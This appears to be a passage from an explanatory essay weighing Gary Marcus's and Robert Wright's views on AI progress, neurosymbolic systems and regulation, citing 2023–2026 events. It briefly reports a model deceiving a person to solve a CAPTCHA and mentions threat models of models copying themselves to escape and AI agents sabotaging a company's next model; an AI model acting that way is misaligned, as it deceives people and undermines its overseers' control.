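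Mathematics is a harder case for Marcus. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 articles containing full or partial solutions to 372 open problems in 17 branches of mathematics. OpenAI says its model worked for an average of three hours on each result (Proofs and Prompts, 2026, *Human skepticism and formal verification*). In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers open since 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #196*).

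A model can't copy the proof of an open problem from its training text. It might still find one by combining known methods, as human mathematicians often do. But Marcus told Greene that language models tend to stay close to their training data, and that he mostly didn't see them combine things nobody had thought to combine. He also said he hadn't seen many good results in which AI made new discoveries on its own, but that remark is now out of date.

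Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that OpenAI had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate. He thought the system might be either a real step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning human-like flexibility across unfamiliar problems, or only a clever use of a proof checker. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months, and doubted that current AI could have done it alone.

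Marcus's best reply is that mathematics and programming are special because developers can generate as many practice problems as they like and have a program check every answer. They can't do that for predictions about a war or a new product. This claim is narrower than his doubt in 2018 that deep learning could handle abstraction at all well. METR's finding that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score is some evidence against it.

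The computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton object to the new proofs for another reason. They argue that a theorem becomes part of mathematical knowledge only when people have read, criticized and absorbed it, and that hundreds of unread proofs amount to pollution. Even if they are right and people don't understand the proofs, that doesn't show that the machine lacked whatever it needed to find them.

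Reliability remains the strongest part of Marcus's case. freeCodeCamp's *That's embarrassing* (2026) reports that even the best models were still hallucinating in mid-2026. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), Marcus cited studies in which companies had gained little from generative AI, though he granted that there was "an argument that things are improving". He had predicted that the faults would last, and they have, though whether they are now rare enough to tolerate depends on the job.

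### Has the industry built the hybrids Marcus wanted?

Marcus thinks recent progress proves him right because, he says, it comes largely from adding symbolic methods. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), he wrote about leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He found a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points, made up largely of if-then rules that early AI researchers would have recognized. He called this a "massive vindication" and counted any model that runs code as neurosymbolic too.

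Marcus is correct if a hybrid is any neural network combined with symbolic methods. But ordinary software is full of if-then rules, so nearly any product containing a language model would qualify. GPT-4 could already write and run programs when Marcus spoke to Wright, so one of the field's best-known systems was already a hybrid by this definition when he complained that the field had neglected hybrids.

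When a model adds two long numbers by writing a program, the program contains variables and works for any numbers, which is what Marcus had always said reliable arithmetic requires. This supports his view that exact work needs explicit rules. But the neural network wrote the program, which undermines the idea that networks trained on text can't produce such rules themselves.

Lean, the proof checker used in much of the recent mathematics, fits his description better. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. The language model proposes steps and Lean rejects the bad ones, so the symbolic part provides a guarantee that the network can't, although Lean doesn't come up with the idea for the proof.

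Marcus also claimed that Claude Code was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because of scaling (using bigger models and more data). The leaked code shows that the symbolic parts exist, but not how much they contribute. Measuring that would require testing older and newer models in the same surrounding software, and testing the same model with and without that software. A reader commenting on Marcus's essay doubted that the system was a true hybrid, because its rules mostly restrain an unpredictable model and don't give it a stable picture of the world.

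Marcus described a more direct comparison in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. In an experiment at Tufts University, Timothy Duggan and colleagues gave the Tower of Hanoi puzzle to two models of a kind used in robotics and to a hybrid with a symbolic planner. The hybrid solved the three-block version 95 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the better of the other two. It solved a four-block version it had never seen 78 per cent of the time, while the others failed, and it used almost a hundred times less energy. But its designers had built it for this kind of puzzle, and Marcus acknowledged that a general-purpose system would have to work out for itself what each problem needs. He called hybrids a starting point and said that Claude Code still made plenty of mistakes.

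Other researchers think Marcus is wrong about the direction AI research should take. According to Scientific American, Yann LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, said that adding a more hand-crafted symbolic element was "probably a mistake". Sutton is known for "the bitter lesson", his argument that general methods using more computing power have repeatedly beaten systems with human knowledge built in. A language model that learns when to call a calculator arguably fits both Sutton's view and Marcus's.

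### The prediction for 2030

Marcus complained to Wright that the field was too narrow and that the transformer was "taking all the oxygen". A year later, in The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), he said that committing entirely to language models starved any alternative that might be better. He expected the field to regret this by 2030.

Most of the alternatives that have succeeded so far contain transformers. If people in 2030 conclude that developers should have connected language models to symbolic tools earlier, Marcus can fairly claim to have said so, but the evidence of 2026 is against him if he meant that the transformer was the wrong foundation. It will be hard to settle which approach deserved the money, because the rivals he thinks would have done better never received comparable funding.

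Marcus's shorter-term forecasts have a mixed record. Five months after the conversation, Marcus (2024) wrote in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* that generative AI would "soon flame out", but the technology has not done so. In the same essay he backed two Google DeepMind systems that combined neural networks with symbolic reasoning about mathematics, which was a better guess about where progress would come from.

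Marcus's financial predictions may yet turn out better. As technology shares fell in November 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Game over, man* that the AI bubble seemed to have popped. But he attributes the companies' difficulty making profits partly to the fact that they all sell much the same product, which would keep prices down even if the models never made a mistake.

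## How did each man want AI regulated, and did they want it slowed?

It can seem odd that Marcus wanted governments to restrain language models when he says the models are so poor. He and Wright discussed whether his views were paradoxical near the start of the conversation, and Marcus had already answered the question in print almost a year earlier.

### Why unreliable AI can be dangerous

In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, written the week he signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, Marcus distinguished two dangers that people often conflate. One was that superintelligent machines would escape human control, which many writers feared. The other, which worried him more in the near term, was "mediocre AI" that makes mistakes but has millions of users and access to the outside world. He argued that power matters more than intelligence for this risk, since a single idiot with the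 nuclear codes could destroy the world. A company called Adept had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any software, and OpenAI had observed a model tricking a person into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block programs.

Marcus could consistently hold that the models were too unreliable for honest users but good enough for criminals, because deliberate misuse can succeed even when the models often fail. A patient who asks a chatbot about drug interactions needs the right answer, but a fraudster who sends a million machine-written emails will find 100 victims even if only one email in 10,000 works.

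A listener commenting on Wright's episode objected that pointing out current AI's failings does little to answer people who fear later systems. Marcus had partly addressed this in his essay, where he called language models a dress rehearsal for technology that might be harder to control. But he didn't expect extinction. In late May 2023, OpenAI head Sam Altman and others signed a statement about reducing "the risk of extinction" from AI, but Marcus did not, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). He told an interviewer that the extinction scenarios were "not that concrete" and that he worried more generally about systems nobody could control very well (Taipei Times, 2023).

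### What Marcus told the Senate

On 16 May 2023 Marcus testified to a Senate subcommittee beside Altman and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing remarks that ChatGPT had written and a voice-cloning program had read in his voice. The official transcript is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

Marcus told the senators that AI would produce persuasive lies on a scale nobody had seen before, and that people would use them to influence elections and markets. He also described harms that had already happened. A chatbot had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that didn't exist. Another seemed to have played a part in a person's suicide. A third, available to millions of children, had told a user who claimed to be a 13-year-old girl how to lie to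 her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. A lawyer had told him that defendants were starting to claim that real evidence was fake.

He made two main proposals in his opening statement. He wanted independent scientists to get access to AI systems before their wide release, as part of a safety evaluation resembling a clinical trial. He also thought the world might eventually need a neutral international body like CERN, the European physics laboratory, to work on AI safety.

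Marcus became more specific when Senator John Kennedy demanded plain English. He wanted a safety review before widespread deployment, like the one the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conducts for medicines. If a company is going to introduce something to 100 million people, he said, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it." He also wanted public money for research into making AI trustworthy, and an agency that would monitor systems after release and could recall them. He told another senator that the agency should probably have Cabinet rank because the risks were numerous and the technology was moving fast.

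The review would be based on a safety case, in which the developer argues, with evidence, that a system's benefits outweigh its harms. Outside scientists would then judge whether the developer had addressed enough of the risks. Marcus's example was Auto-GPT, a program that gave a language model access to the internet and source code. Before releasing something like that, a developer would have to reassure the scientists about cybersecurity. He told TechCrunch that week that there should be one trial, then another, and a large-scale release only once people were confident about the balance of risks.

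The comparison with medicine has limits, because a drug trial tests one treatment for a particular condition, while people can use a chatbot for almost anything. Senator Mazie Hirono pointed out that the same tool could write a joke or help with election fraud. A trial would also miss rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 100,000, a trial with 10,000 people would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding no cases, but among 100 million users there would be about 1,000. Marcus's plan allows for this by including checks both before and after release.

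The following month, Marcus (2023), in *Replies to Senate Queries*, gave the senators a longer list. It included:

- a national AI agency, and work towards a global one
- compulsory audits of systems already in use
- licensing and watermarking, so that courts could trace a harm to the company responsible
- much more openness about training data
- permission from artists and writers before a company trains on their work

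Small deployments for research would need little more than registration. He also proposed that after perhaps three years, systems that couldn't identify and pay the sources of their output should lose access to copyrighted material. The rule would have been severe because, as he acknowledged, nobody yet knew how to build software that could comply.

### How his plan differed from Altman's

Altman also asked for regulation, which surprised several senators. He and Marcus agreed on more than either might have expected, but they disagreed about what should trigger regulation.

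| | Altman | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that need approval | Models above a threshold of capability, or of computing power used in training | Systems that a company wants to release to very large numbers of people |
| What the developer must show | That the model passes set tests, for instance that it can't copy itself and escape | That the benefits outweigh the harms |
| Who checks | A licensing agency and independent auditors | An agency and independent scientists |
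| Power after release | The agency can take the licence away | The agency can recall the system |
| Smaller projects | Lighter rules for less capable models | Simple registration for small research deployments |

Altman told Hirono that he had future systems in mind, not what models could do in 2023. Marcus wanted the rules to cover the chatbots people were already using. Altman's scheme might not cover a weak chatbot with 100 million users, and Marcus's might not cover a powerful model that a company used only internally.

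Others at the hearing doubted the whole approach. Montgomery thought the government should regulate particular uses of AI through existing agencies. Senator Josh Hawley said companies usually end up controlling the agencies meant to supervise them, and suggested letting injured people sue instead. Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, warned that companies would "run circles around" any agency that lacked money and scientists.

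### A global agency, and who would write its rules

Marcus and Anka Reuel had recently argued in The Economist for an international AI agency. In *Two models of AI oversight*, Marcus recalls that Altman told him before the Senate hearing that he liked the idea. Marcus said Altman should tell the Senate, but didn't expect him to. When Marcus raised the subject at the hearing, Altman asked to speak and supported him, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a precedent.

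CERN is a laboratory where countries share the cost of research, while the IAEA sends inspectors to nuclear sites to check that governments are keeping their promises. An AI version of CERN might discover how to make models safer but be unable to make any company use the results.

Senator Richard Durbin asked how an international body would get authority over companies outside the United States. Marcus said the question was "over my pay grade", but he thought companies might support such a body out of self-interest, because training a separate model for each of 190 countries' rules would be ruinously expensive. Altman suggested that the US government could use its influence over the supply of advanced chips to get other countries to accept common standards.

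Marcus soon became less hopeful. He was pleased when the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called in June 2023 for AI equivalents of both CERN and the IAEA, but he also saw politicians meeting technology executives with hardly any scientists in the room. He feared regulatory capture, in which large companies would shape the rules to protect themselves from smaller competitors while doing little for the public. Marcus had sat about three feet from Altman at the hearing and thought Altman was at least partly sincere. But he argued that Altman's sincerity didn't matter, because Microsoft reportedly had access to OpenAI's models and could press ahead whatever Altman wanted.

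### Wright's case for international rules

Three days after the hearing, Wright (2023) also discussed Altman's motives in *Earthling*. He mentioned the suspicion that Altman wanted regulation to hold back smaller rivals, and added that Altman might simply care about humanity. But Wright was more interested in Altman's support for international regulation, because he thought national rules alone couldn't govern AI.

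Wright wrote that guiding AI wisely would "probably mean slowing" it. He admitted that some well-informed people thought this basically impossible. But others thought failure could be fatal, so he concluded that governments had to try. He called for international cooperation on a possibly unprecedented scale.

Wright thought fear of AI might slightly soften American nationalists' long-standing opposition to global governance. A Reuters/Ipsos poll had found that 61 per cent of Americans, and 70 per cent of Trump supporters, believed AI could threaten civilization.

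Senator Lindsey Graham had warned at the hearing that no world organisation would work unless somebody did something about China. The Biden administration's approach to China was to restrict its access to the most powerful chips. Wright thought this could only work temporarily, because it guaranteed that China would learn to make such chips itself. He also thought it made war more likely, because if China could no longer buy chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, it would have less to lose from an invasion that destroyed the company's factories.

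His argument weakens Altman's proposal, which depended on the same control over chips. If American influence will fade as China builds its own chip industry, that is a reason to seek an agreement early. But China has less reason to sign one if it expects to catch up.

Wright and Marcus wanted compatible kinds of AI regulation in 2023. Marcus described in some detail what a regulator should do but left the diplomacy to others. Wright focused on the diplomacy and said little about what an inspector would look for.

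### What they said about slowing AI in 2024

Wright and Marcus also discussed whether anyone could, or should, slow AI development, but there is little written evidence of what they said. One listener commented that Wright was wrong to think a slowdown or pause was possible (Wright). In the same list of Wright's supposed mistakes, the listener argued against an American tax on AI. Wright therefore probably proposed such a tax, or at least defended one, but the only evidence is this one hostile comment. The commenters didn't report Marcus's answer.

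In March 2023, Marcus signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. When Hawley asked whether he endorsed that, Marcus said he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally". He wanted a moratorium on deployment until developers had good safety cases, but wasn't sure anyone needed to stop training the next model. Altman opposed a pause of fixed length and asked what would happen when the six months ended.

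The listener objected that the tax would drive research out of the United States, that the rest of the world would never adopt the same tax, and that if it did, the biggest companies would just pay and gain an advantage over everyone else.

Whether the first objection holds depends on what the government taxes. A tax on research would give companies a reason to leave, but a tax on selling AI services to Americans would apply wherever a company did its research. Rivals abroad could still pull ahead in models they didn't sell in America, including military ones, which is why Wright thought national policy wasn't enough. The listener's second objection amounts to a prediction that international agreement will fail.

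The third is a good objection to a flat fee or heavy paperwork. Governments could avoid much of the problem by exempting small projects, as both Altman and Marcus suggested. The listener was probably right, though, that a modest tax wouldn't stop the largest companies. If a company doubles its spending on computing every year, a tax that adds 20 per cent to the cost would make it reach each level of computing about three months later. Such a tax would raise money, but a government that wanted a long delay would need a much higher tax or a direct limit.

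### Their positions since then

In *The best simple argument for Pausing AI?* (2025), Marcus made a case for a limited pause. He reasoned that a system must be able to follow rules before anyone can make it obey laws or ethical principles. Language models couldn't reliably follow even the rules of chess, so perhaps developers should stop rolling them out where lives depended on them, as in the armed forces or infrastructure.

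Several readers replied that this was a reason to restrict the models' use, not to stop developing them. One worried more about a system that could follow our rules but didn't want to. Another pointed out that AI agents writing a company's code or guarding its data centre could sabotage its next model before the public had used either the agents or the new model. Marcus's focus on public release doesn't address that danger.

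By 2026 Marcus was willing to go further. In June another X user told him that no laboratory could slow down. Marcus (2026) answered that it was "a choice", and that the leading laboratories would eventually cause tremendous harm if they kept refusing. A company that slowed down alone might lose ground to its rivals, but a government might still be able to make them all slow down together.

In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to a summary by Andrew Curran, which Marcus (2026) quoted in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would pause all AI development in the United States and ban systems that matched or exceeded human cognitive performance. Marcus opposed a permanent ban by one country, but he thought a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, might be necessary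 until people knew more about regulating AI and controlling its behaviour. This was a considerable change from 2023, when he wanted to hold back releases and let research continue.

Six days later, in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) called for a public boycott. He quoted Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Marcus still didn't worry much about extinction, because humans are resilient and live in many different places. He objected that the companies were taking enormous risks without the public's consent or a serious plan for dealing with them.

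Marcus also argued in his policy book, *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024), that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause. By 2026 some opponents of regulation were saying that liability would be enough. Marcus replied in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026) that both were necessary. A lawsuit normally begins after somebody has been harmed, and the victim needs a legal standard to cite and a way to find out what the system did. In October, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reported his view that the White House's safety frameworks were not enough either.

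Wright has stayed closer to his 2023 position. He set out the case for slowing down while discussing *The God Test* on The Cognitive Revolution's *The God We Deserve*. He also talked there about "gratuitous" arms races and US-China relations, and tried to state the best case for Anthropic's strategy of racing to stay in the lead. According to Lawfare, he considers it self-defeating to think of AI as a race with China. He also recommends mindfulness meditation, because he thinks countries will cooperate only if people get better at seeing their rivals' point of view.

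Slowing AI down is a typical non-zero-sum problem. China and the United States might both be safer if both slowed down, but each has reason to keep going if it expects the other to cheat. Understanding each other's fears could help them reach an agreement, but they would still need some way to check that both were keeping to it.

In September 2026 some people with the power to slow AI development backed the idea. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging the leading companies to improve their models more slowly. According to *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026), Altman and Elon Musk quickly signed it and the White House pushed back. Goertzel doubted that Amodei's call would lead to anything. Later that month President Trump said the country must not lose its lead over China (PBS News). He hadn't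 moved in the direction Wright had hoped for.

### What became of the 2023 proposals

Congress has not created the agency Marcus asked for, and he was still asking for it in September 2026. No federal law requires a company to prove that a chatbot is safe before releasing it. Government institutes in the United States and Britain test some models before release, but the companies take part voluntarily. Rao (2026) reported in *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future* that one of the scientists known as the "godfathers of AI" was still arguing in October 2026 that governments should treat AI like medicine or aviation.

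Some of Marcus's other proposals have become law elsewhere, at least in part. The European Union's AI Act, which was still a bill at the time of the hearing, passed in 2024. It requires developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data, and developers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce serious risks. It also requires machine-generated content to be marked, and it lets the European Commission order a recall. But developers don't need a licence to release a general-purpose model. California passed a narrower law in 2025 that makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

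China comes closest to requiring review of AI before release. Since 2023 it has required companies to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many chatbots to the public. The review is partly political censorship, so it isn't what Marcus wanted, but it is evidence against the claim that any country that checks AI before release must fall far behind.

The international proposals have made the least progress. In 2025 the United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI, which resembles the climate panel that Senator Chris Coons suggested to Marcus as a model. The panel can assess evidence, but it can't inspect a company or stop a release. The CERN for AI safety that Marcus proposed doesn't exist, and neither does the inspectorate that Altman compared to the IAEA.
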